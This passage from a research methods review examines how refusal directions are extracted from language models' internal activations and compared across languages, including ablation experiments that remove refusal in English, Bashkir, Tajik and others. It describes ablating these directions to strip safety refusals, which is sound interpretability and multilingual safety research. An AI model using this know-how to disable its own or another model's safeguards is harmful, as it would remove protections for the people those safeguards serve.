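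The choice of position can greatly change the extracted direction, even within English. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, extracted directions in four small chat models from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. One method used the activation at the last template token. The other took the highest value of each entry in the activation vector across all the prompt's tokens. At the same layer, the two directions were about 73 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.29), although both distinguished harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly. If one direction had come from English and the other from Thai, the difference would have looked like evidence of two mechanisms.

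Part of that 73-degree angle may come from the method of taking maxima, since rotating the activation space would change which maxima the method finds. The angle therefore shows that directions from different extraction methods are not comparable, but it does not measure the difference between harmfulness and refusal. Llorente-Saguer's experiments with models whose refusal direction other developers had removed address more directly what the model encodes. Harmful prompts were as easy to detect in those models as in the originals, which supports the view that models recognise harm separately from refusing.

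Reading both positions in every language would show at which stage refusal fails. If a model separates harmful from harmless Yoruba prompts at the end of the instruction but not at the last template token, it detects the harm but does not turn that into a refusal. If it separates them at neither position, the failure comes earlier. Newer training methods may change the result. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that couples the harmfulness and refusal directions, and a model trained this way might give similar directions at both positions.

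### The same layer for every language, or a different one

A researcher can extract every language's direction at the same layer, usually the one that works best in English, or choose a layer for each language. Using the same layer keeps the comparison simple, but it puts a language at a disadvantage if the model processes refusal in that language at a different depth. Ivanova's results for Bashkir suggest that this can happen. At layer 30 of 48, where the English direction came from, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one, with a cosine of about −0.01. But across all layers and template tokens, the two directions were most similar around layers 35 to 40. The similarity between the Tajik and English directions had a weaker and earlier peak, around layers 20 to 25.

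Ivanova concludes that the model has a refusal signal in these languages, but at a different layer than in English. If this is right, a study that used only layer 30 would understate how universal refusal is. There are two reasons to be cautious about this conclusion.

Ivanova's heatmaps, like those of Wang and colleagues, compare a single source direction with differences in means from every layer. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, similarity tends to be highest near the layer that the source direction came from, as it was in the fourteen-language study. A late peak for Bashkir could therefore mean only that the procedure selected a late layer for Bashkir, possibly by chance because there were so few refusals. Comparing the two languages' differences in means at the same layer, for every layer, would rule this out.

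The peak is also the highest of many values. With 48 layers and five token positions, each pair of languages has 240 cosines, and some will be fairly high by chance. Picking the highest makes refusal look more universal than it is, while comparing only at layer 30 makes it look less so. Choosing the layer on one set of prompts and measuring the similarity on another removes the bias from picking the highest value.

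Similarity at a later layer also does not show that the direction has any effect there. A direction that appears only at layer 37 may result from the decision to refuse rather than cause it. Ivanova's transfer results, in which the Bashkir direction had almost no effect in English, do not settle which it is. A direct test would extract Bashkir directions at layer 30 and at layers 35 to 40, remove each in turn, and compare the effects in Bashkir and English.

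### How sampling noise makes directions look different

Every extracted direction is an estimate from a limited number of prompts, and another sample would give a slightly different one. In a space with thousands of dimensions, small errors in each dimension add up. The numbers in the following example are made up for illustration, except 3,584, which is the number of entries in the residual stream of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

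Suppose that, within each class of prompts, every entry of the activation varies independently with variance *s*². The average of 128 prompts then has a variance of *s*²/128 in each entry. The difference between two such averages has twice that, or *s*²/64. Over 3,584 entries, the expected squared length of the noise is

3,584 × *s*²/64 = 56*s*²

Suppose the true difference between harmful and harmless prompts also has a squared length of 56*s*², and is the same in English and in a second language. Each estimate is the sum of the true difference and its own noise, so its squared length is about 112*s*². The noise in the two languages is unrelated, so on average only the true difference contributes to the dot product of the two estimates, which is about 56*s*². The expected cosine is therefore roughly 56/112 = 0.5, even though the true directions are identical.

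If the true difference in the second language points the same way but is only half as long, its squared length is 14*s*² and that of the estimate is 70*s*². The dot product falls to 28*s*², and the cosine to

28 / √(112 × 70) ≈ 0.32

A weaker signal thus looks like a different direction, and we would expect a weaker signal in a language where the model seldom refuses. The filter on refusal scores makes this worse because it leaves fewer prompts. If only 32 harmful prompts remain in the second language, the noise there rises from 56*s*² to 140*s*², and the cosine falls from 0.32 to 0.21.

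A direction this noisy can still classify prompts very accurately. In the example, the averages of the two classes are about 7.5 standard deviations apart, so the estimated direction, though at 45 degrees to the true one, would still classify more than 99 per cent of new English prompts correctly. High classification accuracy, such as Llorente-Saguer found, is therefore no evidence that a direction is precise enough to compare with another.

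Real activations vary more in some directions than in others. If a few directions account for most of the variation, the expected cosines in the example stay roughly the same, but individual results scatter more widely around them. The signal in real models may also be much stronger than in the example. Removing the English direction stops almost all refusals in safety-aligned languages, which would be surprising if the estimate were 45 degrees off. The example is more relevant to languages like Yoruba and Bashkir, where the signal is weaker and the samples are probably smaller.

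Confidence intervals show this uncertainty only if they include the extraction step. Ivanova gives an interval of 4 to 8 per cent for compliance in English after removing the Bashkir direction. She resampled the judgements of the model's replies but kept the direction fixed, so the interval shows how precisely she measured that direction's effect, but not how much the effect would vary if she had extracted the direction from other prompts.

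### How shared prompts make directions look alike

The calculation assumed that the noise in the two languages was unrelated, which is not true if both directions come from translations of the same prompts. For example, if the English sample happens to contain unusually many prompts about computer fraud, the harmful average shifts towards that topic. The average in the second language then shifts the same way, because its sample contains the same prompts in translation.

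Suppose that, as a result, the noise in the two languages has a correlation of 0.6. The noise then contributes 0.6 × 56*s*² = 33.6*s*² to the dot product, so the cosine is 33.6/112 = 0.3 even if the true differences are perpendicular. That is almost the same as the 0.32 for parallel directions of unequal length and separate prompts, so a cosine of about 0.3 could come from two languages with the same refusal direction or from two with perpendicular ones.

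The table below gives the expected cosine for several such cases, with the same illustrative numbers.

| True directions | Separate prompts | Same prompts, translated |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel, equally long | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Parallel, one half as long | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Perpendicular, equally long | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Perpendicular, one half as long | 0.00 | 0.38 |

The column that applies to the fourteen-language study depends on how much the samples overlap. Wang and colleagues' repository contains the same training, validation and test prompts in every language, and its instructions describe a separate run for each language. The runs therefore draw on a common pool, but they may not select the same 128 prompts. The filter makes an exact match less likely because it discards different prompts in each language. Random samples would still overlap: if the same 256 prompts passed the filter in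 two languages, samples of 128 from each would share about 64 prompts. Anyone who reruns the code can measure the overlap by recording which prompts each run selects.

The samples probably overlap most between languages in which the model refuses nearly every prompt, since almost the whole pool passes the filter. Yoruba has fewer usable prompts, so its sample overlaps less with those of other languages and gives a noisier direction. Both effects would make the Yoruba direction look more different from the rest. Some of the contrast between the parallel directions in safety-aligned languages and the divergent one in Yoruba may therefore come from the samples.

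### Checking a direction against itself

Split-half reliability, a method from psychological testing, can correct for both kinds of bias. It estimates how repeatable a measurement is by making it twice, on two halves of the data. Here, the researcher randomly divides the English prompts into halves A and B and uses the same division in every language, so that a prompt and its translations are always in the same half. In each language, the researcher then extracts one direction from half A and another from half B, both at the same layer and token position.

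The cosine between a language's own two directions is its reliability. To compare two languages, the researcher takes half A from one and half B from the other, so that no prompt contributes to both directions. Dividing by the reliabilities then corrects for the noise that remains:

corrected cosine = *c*(English A, Yoruba B) / √(*c*(English A, English B) × *c*(Yoruba A, Yoruba B))

where *c* is the cosine similarity between two directions.

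In the illustrative example, each half has 64 prompts per class, so the noise doubles to 112*s*². The reliability is 56/168, or about 0.33, for English and 14/126, or about 0.11, for a language whose true difference is half as long. If the true directions are parallel, the cosine between English half A and the other language's half B is about 0.19. Dividing this by the square root of the product of the reliabilities, also about 0.19, gives a corrected cosine of 1, the true value. If the true directions are perpendicular, both the raw and corrected cosines are about zero, because the languages no longer share any sampling noise.

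When reliability is low, a single split gives an unstable answer because the correction divides one small, noisy number by another, and the result can exceed 1. Averaging over many random splits helps. If the two directions from each split of a language's prompts still barely resemble each other on average, the data are too noisy to determine whether that language's direction matches the English one. Pooling prompts from several languages would reduce the noise, but it would require assuming that their directions are similar, which is what the comparison is meant to test.

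The same check works for behaviour. A researcher can extract a direction from each half of the Bashkir data, remove each from the model in turn, and see whether either removal stops refusal in English. If the two directions are nearly parallel and removing either has no effect in English, the model represents something different in Bashkir. If the two directions are unrelated, the poor transfer shows only that the extraction failed. To keep the check fair, the researcher has to choose the layer and token position using prompts from neither half.

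Split-half reliability detects only errors that vary from one sample of prompts to another. If all the harmful prompts in a collection differ from the harmless ones in length, topic or phrasing, both halves contain the same difference, and the resulting direction will be highly reliable in every language even if it is unrelated to refusal.

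## Choosing the harmful and harmless prompts

If the harmful and harmless prompts differ in the same way throughout a collection, split-half checks cannot detect the difference, so a researcher has to address it when choosing the prompts.

Wang and colleagues used Google Translate to translate all the prompts for PolyRefuse. The harmful prompts come from AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful instructions from research on adversarial attacks; MaliciousInstruct, a similar set; and TDC2023, from the Trojan Detection Challenge competition. The harmless prompts come from Alpaca.

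### Differences that translation copies into every language

Translation preserves most of the differences in topic, vocabulary and phrasing between the harmful and harmless prompts. These differences can make the directions for two languages nearly parallel even if the languages have separate refusal mechanisms.

For example, suppose an activation has three entries. The first measures how much a prompt resembles the harmful collections in topic and wording, the second triggers refusal only in English, and the third triggers it only in Thai. Harmless prompts are at (0, 0, 0) in both languages, harmful English prompts at (2, 1, 0) and harmful Thai prompts at (2, 0, 1). The English and Thai differences in means have a cosine similarity of 4/5 = 0.8, although a different entry triggers refusal in each language.

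An ablation experiment would reveal this, because removing the English direction from a harmful Thai prompt moves it to (0.4, −0.8, 1), which leaves the Thai refusal entry unchanged. The model would still refuse. Wang and colleagues found that removing the English direction stops most refusals in Thai, so their results rule out completely separate mechanisms of this kind.

Ablation does not show whether the shared direction represents harm or style, because a model could use the style of a prompt as a cue for refusal. Removing the style component would then stop refusal in every language, as long as the test prompts had the same style. The test prompts in PolyRefuse do have the same style, because they are also translations of English safety tests. Requests that Thai speakers wrote themselves might trigger refusal through other cues, which the ablation would not remove.

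The harmful and harmless prompt collections differ greatly in surface features such as wording. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts using a model's final-layer activations. Their harmful sets included AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, and their harmless sets included Alpaca. These classifiers were more than 98 per cent accurate, but a simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95 per cent.

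They then replaced each prompt's harmful content with harmless content, keeping the grammar and length the same. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a classifier trained on AdvBench and Alpaca labelled only 21 per cent of the rewritten AdvBench prompts as harmless. When the researchers also paraphrased the prompts to change their form, it labelled 96 per cent as harmless. The classifiers they tested also labelled as harmful 40 to 80 per cent of a set of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process (a running program).

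These results concern detection, and a model's own refusals may depend on different cues. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) describes an experiment that varied harmful content and alarming vocabulary separately. Refusal followed the content more closely than the vocabulary.

Two small experiments posted on an online forum suggest different conclusions. The first tested the effect of register, here meaning whether a sentence is a command or a statement. The experimenter wrote 20 sets of four sentences (a harmful command, a neutral command, a harmful statement and a neutral statement) and projected them onto a "refusal" direction in nine models with up to 8 billion parameters. Register had a much larger effect than content (0.64 against 0.08 on a measure of explained variance that runs from 0 to 1).

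However, that direction came from stock phrases of refusal and agreement, averaged over all their tokens, rather than from harmful and harmless prompts. AdvBench and Alpaca both consist mainly of commands, so most of this particular difference should cancel out when a researcher subtracts one average from the other.

The second experiment tested whether pairing harmful prompts with unrelated harmless ones affects the direction. The experimenter had a language model generate 1,000 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, where the two prompts in each pair shared a topic and differed mainly in intent. In Qwen-1.8B-Chat, the direction from these pairs was almost the same as one from unrelated prompts, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 or more at most layers, and it worked only slightly better.

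If that figure held in other models and languages, the confound would be too small to explain parallel directions. Suppose the direction from matched prompts is pure refusal, and the direction from unrelated prompts adds a perpendicular style component. If the cosine between the two is *c*, style accounts for 1 − *c*² of the squared length of the second direction. Two languages that shared only the style component would then have a cosine of

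1 − 0.95² ≈ 0.10

The comparison comes from one small model in one language, but it would be easy to repeat in all fourteen. A researcher would extract both directions in each language and report the cosine similarity between them.

### Matching harmful prompts with harmless twins

Matching the harmful and harmless prompts in topic and form removes differences that translation would otherwise copy into each language. In the three-entry example, harmless prompts in the same style as the harmful ones would have their mean at (2, 0, 0). The difference in means would then be (0, 1, 0) in English and (0, 0, 1) in Thai. The cosine between these would be zero, correctly indicating that the two languages use separate mechanisms.

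Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, used 100 pairs of this kind in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, and still found closely aligned harmfulness directions across the six languages. So differences in topic probably don't explain all of the similarity between languages in studies with unmatched prompts, at least for harmfulness.

A harmless prompt matched closely to a harmful one may itself cause a refusal. Subtracting its activation would then remove part of the refusal signal along with the topic. *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (2026) reports problems with using topic-matched prompts as a baseline for finding directions to remove, and this may be one cause of them.

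A researcher should therefore check in each language that the model answers the harmless prompts. If it answered them in English but refused many of them in Thai, the Thai direction would be weaker for a reason unrelated to how the model refuses harmful requests. Translation can also spoil a pair of harmful and harmless prompts that differ by only one word, if the target language uses the same word for both meanings.

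Matched twins control for topic but not for harm, so the resulting direction could still be a harmfulness direction.

### Comparing refused prompts with answered ones

The four groups of prompts that Zhao and colleagues compared (harmful or harmless, refused or answered) could also provide two estimates of the refusal direction in each language:

- the average for refused harmful prompts minus the average for answered harmful prompts
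- the average for refused harmless prompts minus the average for answered harmless prompts

If the two estimates point the same way, the direction follows the model's decision rather than the researcher's label. A multilingual study could then test whether each estimate transfers across languages.

Finding enough prompts for every group is difficult. Llama-3.1-8B answers only about 11 of the 572 harmful English prompts in PolyRefuse, and Gemma-2-9B answers only about two. Languages in which the models refuse harmful prompts less often are more suitable. In Yoruba, Gemma answers about 324 harmful prompts and refuses about 248, which would be enough for a reasonably precise estimate. Wang and colleagues' jailbreak vector is the first of these estimates with its sign reversed, but they did not report it for Yoruba.

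Refused and answered prompts differ in more than the model's reply. The refused ones may be more obviously harmful, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a model may answer a harmful prompt because it misjudges the harm. In a translated collection, the answered prompts may also include more bad translations. A refusal direction computed from this comparison in Yoruba could then partly represent whether the prompt makes sense.

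Comparing refused and answered replies to the same prompt would remove these differences, but this is not possible at the template tokens. If a model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers it, its activations just before the reply are identical in both cases, and they differ only once it samples the reply. Kompella and Mahajan compared refused and answered replies at the point where the model gives its verdict. A direction computed there is closer to the behaviour, but it can also reflect the words the model has already written.

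As another control, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* rewrites prompts to change the kind of refusal they elicit while keeping their topic the same.

### Prompts written in the language itself

None of these designs removes the influence of English if the prompts are translated from English. Removing it would require speakers of each language to write both the harmful and the harmless prompts. The available multilingual collections only partly meet this requirement.

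*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful English prompts with translations into nine languages. Native speakers translated the prompts, and other native speakers checked a sample, with a target pass rate of over 97 per cent. MultiJail therefore avoids most machine-translation errors, but its topics and assumptions still come from the English originals.

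Five of MultiJail's non-English languages (Arabic, Chinese, Italian, Korean and Thai) are also in PolyRefuse. A researcher could machine-translate the English MultiJail prompts into these five and compare the resulting refusal directions with those from MultiJail's human translations. Because the content would be the same, any difference beyond sampling noise would come from the translation.

*IndoSafety* (Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2025) is closer to a native collection. Its main set has 2,514 prompts, of which 1,042 are about Indonesian matters such as local religious practices, ethnic stereotypes and separatism. The researchers wrote 321 prompts, expanded them to 1,042 with a language model and checked the results by hand. The rest of the main set consists of machine translations of English safety tests, edited by a native speaker. A separate set has 500 prompts in each of formal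 Indonesian, colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau.

Azmi and colleagues examined 100 machine-translated prompts. Those from one English source were often not fluent, and those from another referred to people and institutions that made little sense in Indonesia. The editor replaced names, ethnic groups, official documents and units of measurement with local equivalents.

Neither collection alone is enough to compute a refusal direction, because neither includes a set of harmless prompts. IndoSafety also contains prompts that a model shouldn't refuse, such as disputed historical questions, where it should explain that there are several interpretations. A researcher would have to select the prompts that call for a refusal and then have native speakers write a harmless counterpart for each.

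Native prompts also introduce bias, because their content and form differ between languages. About three quarters of the IndoSafety prompts that Azmi and colleagues classified by form are questions, while AdvBench consists mainly of commands. Comparing an Indonesian refusal direction computed from IndoSafety with an English one computed from AdvBench would make refusal look more language-specific than it is.

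This effect can be large even within English. Wang, Wei and colleagues found that a Llama classifier trained on another collection of harmful prompts, ForbiddenQuestions, classified only 15 per cent of AdvBench prompts as harmful.

Translated prompts tend to overstate the similarity between languages, and independently written prompts tend to understate it, so using both would give a rough range. Testing directions from translated prompts on independently written ones, and vice versa, would show whether the ablation results depend on the style of English safety tests.

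Some evidence suggests that translation has little effect on how often models behave safely. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports that translation quality explained only about 1 per cent of the variance in its measure of language effects. English was the least safe language in 22 model configurations, the opposite of what one would expect from bad translations. But an accurate translation can still carry over the style of the original, so these results do not address the concern about parallel directions. The paper acknowledges that fully resolving the matter would require a matched collection of natively written prompts.

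### What back-translation cannot detect

Wang and colleagues checked PolyRefuse by translating the harmful test prompts back into English and comparing them with the originals. They used two scores, both out of 100. BLEU measures how many words and short phrases the two versions share, and SBERT measures how similar their meanings are by comparing vectors that a language model produces for each version.

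SBERT similarity was highest for Dutch, at 91.4, and lowest for Yoruba, at 72.4. Thai scored 81.6 and Korean 84.1. The Yoruba score is nine points below the next lowest, though Wang and colleagues describe it as relatively strong. They give no scores for Chinese or Japanese, or for the harmless prompts, which contribute as much to a difference in means as the harmful ones.

The BLEU scores rank the languages differently. Yoruba scored 31.2, above Korean (23.4) and Thai (21.4), because its back-translations kept more of the original words, even though they kept less of the meaning. This could happen if most prompts came back nearly intact while a minority lost an essential word. An average cannot show this, so the distribution of scores would be more informative.

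Back-translation can also miss serious errors. If the translator leaves an English word unchanged, the word comes back perfectly even though a Yoruba speaker might not understand it. If the translation is stilted, translating it back into English can hide the awkwardness. Because a single word can make a request harmful, a prompt can become harmless while staying very similar to the original. A good translation can also get a low score because the system translates badly from Yoruba into English.

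If translation removed the harm from some prompts, refusal would look weaker than it is. Suppose translation made 20 per cent of the Yoruba prompts harmless and Gemma answered all of these. Its compliance rate of 57 per cent would then correspond to about 46 per cent on the prompts that were still harmful. Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Lost in Translation?* that some types of harm survive translation almost intact, while others become distorted or disappear. Translation errors may therefore also change the mix of topics in a language's prompts.

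Comparing each prompt directly with its translation is a better check. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) used two language models to judge whether each translated request preserved the action, target, constraints and usable content of the original. Pass rates ranged from 86.5 to 100 per cent. The paper also repeated the test with a different translator. In a study of refusal directions, a direction that changed with the translator would be unreliable.

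Ivanova reviewed the Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik translations by hand. She is not a native speaker of any of the three and relied on her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi. She is least confident about the Bashkir translations, so some of the weakness of the Bashkir direction could come from the prompts. She also points out that this kind of check cannot guarantee that a prompt is equally harmful to speakers of the target language.

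### Choosing languages

PolyRefuse covers seven language families and seven writing systems, although eight of its fourteen languages are Indo-European. This variety makes it unlikely that the transfer depends on shared vocabulary or a shared alphabet. The dataset provides less evidence about languages with little training data.

*The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) introduced a common way of grading languages by how much data is available for them, from class 0 (least) to class 5 (most). The table below gives the classes and numbers of native speakers that Ivanova lists for seven languages. It also shows Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's compliance before any intervention, for the languages where she measured it.

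| Language | In PolyRefuse originally | Resource class | Native speakers | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | 5 | 380 million | 4.9% |
| Polish | Yes | 4 | 40 million | not measured |
| Thai | Yes | 3 | 20.7 million | not measured |
| Belarusian | No | 3 | 5.1 million | 24.7% |
| Yoruba | Yes | 2 | 47 million | 61.5% |
| Tajik | No | 1 | 8.4 million | 92.0% |
| Bashkir | No | 1 | 1.1 million | 87.9% |

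Wang and colleagues gave Polish, Thai and Yoruba as examples of medium- or low-resource languages. Polish is only one class below English, and Yoruba is the only one of the three below class 3. Ivanova's three additions extend the range down to class 1. She describes them all as having fewer resources than Thai, but Belarusian is in the same class as Thai. The number of speakers is a poor guide to a language's resources, since Yoruba has more speakers than Polish.

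In the table, the model generally complies more often in languages with fewer resources. This makes it hard to tell whether directions from Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba transfer poorly because the model saw little text in those languages or because it seldom refuses in them. Limiting the claim of universality to safety-aligned languages also tends to exclude the languages with the fewest resources.

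Separating the two explanations would require a low-resource language in which the model refuses reliably, or a high-resource one in which it does not. Further safety training in a low-resource language could create the first case. If that language's refusal direction then transferred, the earlier failure would have come from weak refusal, not from a lack of pretraining data.

### The refusal gap in Somali

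Refusal can drop sharply in Somali, which is not in PolyRefuse, and researchers can easily misread the drop. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) tested four models on 100 harmful prompts in English and Somali. The prompts came from AdvBench and HarmBench, a similar collection, and Dahir, a native Somali speaker, verified the translations. A language model labelled each reply as a refusal, compliant or unclear. Unclear replies included those that were incoherent, off-topic or in the wrong language.

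Dahir also gave the models 50 harmless Somali prompts and judged by hand whether the replies were helpful.

| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Complied in Somali | Unclear in Somali | Helpful replies to harmless Somali prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 7% | 12% | 81% | 2% |
| Aya-23-8B | 83% | 5% | 4% | 91% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 25% | 4% | 71% | 0% |
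| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 60% | 10% | 30% | 32% |

The gap in refusal between English and Somali ranged from 40 percentage points in Gemma to 93 in Llama. But unclear replies replaced most of the lost refusals, and the models seldom gave helpful replies even to harmless requests. Of the replies to harmful prompts that were clear enough to classify, about 86 per cent of Gemma's and Qwen's were refusals.

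Llama gave a substantive answer to only 12 per cent of the harmful prompts in Somali, but its compliance rate is 93 per cent if every reply that is not a refusal counts as compliance. The fourteen-language study counted compliance this way. Its compliance rates in Yoruba for Llama, Qwen and Gemma (83, 74 and 57 per cent) are roughly similar to the shares of Somali prompts that the same models did not refuse (93, 75 and 40 per cent), so some of the apparent compliance in Yoruba may also be incoherent text.

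The Somali results are limited because Dahir was both the translator and the only human judge, and because three of the models ran in a compressed form that may have harmed their Somali more than their English. The models may also have seen the English prompts, or close paraphrases, during safety training, while the Somali versions were almost certainly new to them. The same is true of PolyRefuse, which also draws on AdvBench. Familiarity could strengthen refusal in English and make other languages look less safe by comparison, which could be tested with new English prompts.

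Harmless prompts in the target language can be used to check whether a model understands the language, as well as to extract a direction. If the model cannot answer them, a low refusal rate on harmful prompts is weak evidence about its safety training there, and any direction extracted in that language may reflect how poorly the model understands the text.

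## Measuring whether a direction transfers between languages

A high compliance rate after an ablation is evidence of transfer only if the rate was lower before the ablation. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct complies with 92 per cent of harmful prompts in Tajik without any intervention, so 92 per cent compliance after an ablation would not be evidence of transfer. Even a perfect ablation could raise the rate by only 8 percentage points. This ceiling effect occurs in every language in which a model seldom refuses.

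### Correcting for the ceiling

Ivanova corrects for the ceiling with a normalised effect, which divides the rise in compliance by the largest rise that was possible:

normalised effect = (after − before) / (1 − before)

Because the refusal rate is one minus the compliance rate, the normalised effect equals 1 − (refusal rate after ablation / refusal rate before ablation). It is therefore the share of the original refusals that the ablation eliminated. A value of 1 means no refusals remain, 0 means their number did not change, and a negative value means the model refused more often after the ablation.

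For example, removing the English direction raised compliance in Bashkir from 87.9 to 97.7 per cent, so the normalised effect is 0.098/0.121 = 0.81. Removing the Bashkir direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7 to 43.9 per cent. This increase is about twice as large in percentage points, but the normalised effect is only 0.25 because the model initially refused far more often in Belarusian.

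The table below gives compliance with harmful prompts for every pair of languages that Ivanova tested, with the normalised effect in brackets.

| Direction removed | English prompts | Belarusian prompts | Bashkir prompts | Tajik prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% (1.00) | 99.8% (1.00) | 97.7% (0.81) | 99.1% (0.89) |
| Belarusian | 93.2% (0.93) | 95.5% (0.94) | 89.5% (0.13) | 96.5% (0.56) |
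| Bashkir | 5.9% (0.01) | 43.9% (0.25) | 72.2% (−1.30) | 84.6% (−0.91) |
| Tajik | 33.2% (0.30) | 71.9% (0.63) | 88.6% (0.06) | 92.0% (0.00) |

Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree. She calls English safety-aligned, Belarusian partially aligned, and Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba strongly misaligned. The Belarusian results support a middle category. The model complies with a quarter of harmful prompts in Belarusian, yet the Belarusian refusal direction removes 93 per cent of refusals in English.

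She goes too far in concluding that the other two directions do not reliably change refusal in any target language. The Tajik direction eliminated 30 per cent of refusals in English and 63 per cent in Belarusian, and even the Bashkir direction eliminated a quarter of Belarusian refusals. These effects are much weaker than those of the English direction, but they are well above zero.

The Tajik direction also looks twice as effective in Belarusian as in English on the normalised scale, but slightly more effective in English when measured by the odds of compliance (the compliance rate divided by the refusal rate). Removing the direction multiplied these odds by 9.6 in English and by 7.8 in Belarusian. Researchers who rank target languages should check that the ranking holds on both scales.

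### How unstable the measure is near the ceiling

Near the ceiling, the normalised effect depends on very few replies. If each rate comes from 572 test prompts, as in the original PolyRefuse experiments, the model refused about 544 prompts in English before any intervention, 431 in Belarusian, 69 in Bashkir and 46 in Tajik. One extra refusal after an ablation lowers the normalised effect by 0.002 in English and by 0.02 in Tajik.

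Ivanova gives confidence intervals for compliance after each ablation, but not for the baselines or the normalised effects. The table below gives rough 95 per cent intervals for most of the pairs, treating the replies before and after ablation as independent samples of 572.

| Direction removed | Target language | Refusals before | Refusals after | Normalised effect | Rough interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
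| English | Bashkir | 69 | 13 | 0.81 | 0.66 to 0.89 |
| English | Tajik | 46 | 5 | 0.89 | 0.72 to 0.95 |
| Belarusian | Bashkir | 69 | 60 | 0.13 | −0.20 to 0.37 |
| Belarusian | Tajik | 46 | 20 | 0.56 | 0.27 to 0.74 |
| Tajik | English | 544 | 382 | 0.30 | 0.25 to 0.34 |
| Tajik | Belarusian | 431 | 161 | 0.63 | 0.57 to 0.68 |
| Tajik | Bashkir | 69 | 65 | 0.06 | −0.29 to 0.31 |
| Tajik | Tajik | 46 | 46 | 0.00 | −0.48 to 0.33 |
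| Bashkir | Belarusian | 431 | 321 | 0.25 | 0.19 to 0.32 |
| Bashkir | Bashkir | 69 | 159 | −1.30 | −1.97 to −0.78 |
| Bashkir | Tajik | 46 | 88 | −0.91 | −1.70 to −0.37 |

The Tajik direction's effects in English and Belarusian are clearly positive. Its effect on Tajik prompts is unclear, because the data are consistent with anything from a substantial increase in refusals to the loss of a third of them. The same is true of the Belarusian direction in Bashkir, so its value of 0.13 is weak evidence that transfer fails there.

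The two negative results for the Bashkir direction are too large to be sampling noise. Removing a refusal direction should reduce refusals, but removing this one more than doubled them in Bashkir and nearly doubled them in Tajik. The ablation may have made the model worse at both languages, and the judge may have counted some of the confused replies as refusals. Ivanova does not report how the model responded to harmless prompts after the ablation, which would have tested this explanation.

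The lower limit on negative values also differs between languages. It is −0.05 in English, where the model already refuses nearly everything, and −11.5 in Tajik. An average over target languages would therefore depend mostly on the languages near the ceiling, whose values are also the least reliable.

### Adding the direction where refusals are rare

When a model seldom refuses, adding a direction is a better test than removing one because refusal has more room to rise than to fall. When Ivanova added the English direction, compliance fell from about 25 to 1 per cent in Belarusian. In Bashkir and Tajik, where it started higher, it fell only to 41 and 43 per cent.

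Dividing the fall in compliance by the baseline corrects for the higher baseline in Tajik, and gives 0.96 for Belarusian and 0.53 for both Bashkir and Tajik. The direction was therefore equally effective in Bashkir and Tajik, although Ivanova describes the effect as weakest in Tajik.

She added only the English direction. Adding the Bashkir and Tajik directions to prompts in their own languages would have been more informative than removing them, because removal could change only the one in ten or so replies that were refusals, while addition could change the rest. If adding the Tajik direction caused refusals in Tajik, it would be a working refusal direction, and the removal test would have had too few refusals to show it.

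### Separate mechanisms or poor estimates

The Bashkir and Tajik directions could transfer poorly because refusal works differently in those languages, or because the directions are poor estimates of one that all four languages share. Removing the English direction eliminates 81 per cent of refusals in Bashkir and 89 per cent in Tajik, which rules out a wholly separate mechanism in these languages, as in Yoruba.

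The results within each language also suggest that the directions are poorly estimated. The Bashkir direction does not reduce refusal in Bashkir, and there is no sign that the Tajik direction reduces it in Tajik. A direction that does not control refusal in the language it was extracted from is not a refusal direction, so its failure in English is not evidence against transfer. Researchers should first report a direction's effect in its source language, and treat the extraction as failed if the direction does not reduce refusal there.

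A direction estimated from so few refused prompts could well be noisy. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and used directions to classify prompts as harmful or harmless in six low-resource languages. Directions estimated from a few examples in the target language usually did worse than one pooled from ten high-resource languages, but they improved with more examples. We would expect this if small samples were the problem, although classifying prompts is not the same as controlling refusal.

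But noise does not fully explain the result. If the Tajik direction were a noisy estimate of the shared one, ablating it should eliminate some refusals in Tajik as well as in Belarusian. The interval for Tajik reaches only 0.33, well below the 0.63 in Belarusian. Perhaps the model refuses the few remaining Tajik prompts most firmly, and partial ablation is not enough. It is also possible, as in Yoruba, that a local component works only together with the shared direction.

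A single cosine similarity cannot explain why a direction transfers from one language to another but not back, because cosine similarity is symmetric. At layer 30, the cosine between the Bashkir and English directions is about −0.01. This is consistent with the Bashkir direction's lack of effect in English, but the English direction works well in Bashkir.

The silhouette scores were 0.356 for English, 0.169 for Belarusian, 0.085 for Yoruba, 0.065 for Tajik and 0.046 for Bashkir. Ivanova points out that Belarusian, the best separated of the three languages she added, also responded most strongly to the English direction. But she measured all the scores at the layer and token position that worked best for English, so they may understate the separation in a language that the model processes at a different depth.

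### Automatic judges of refusal

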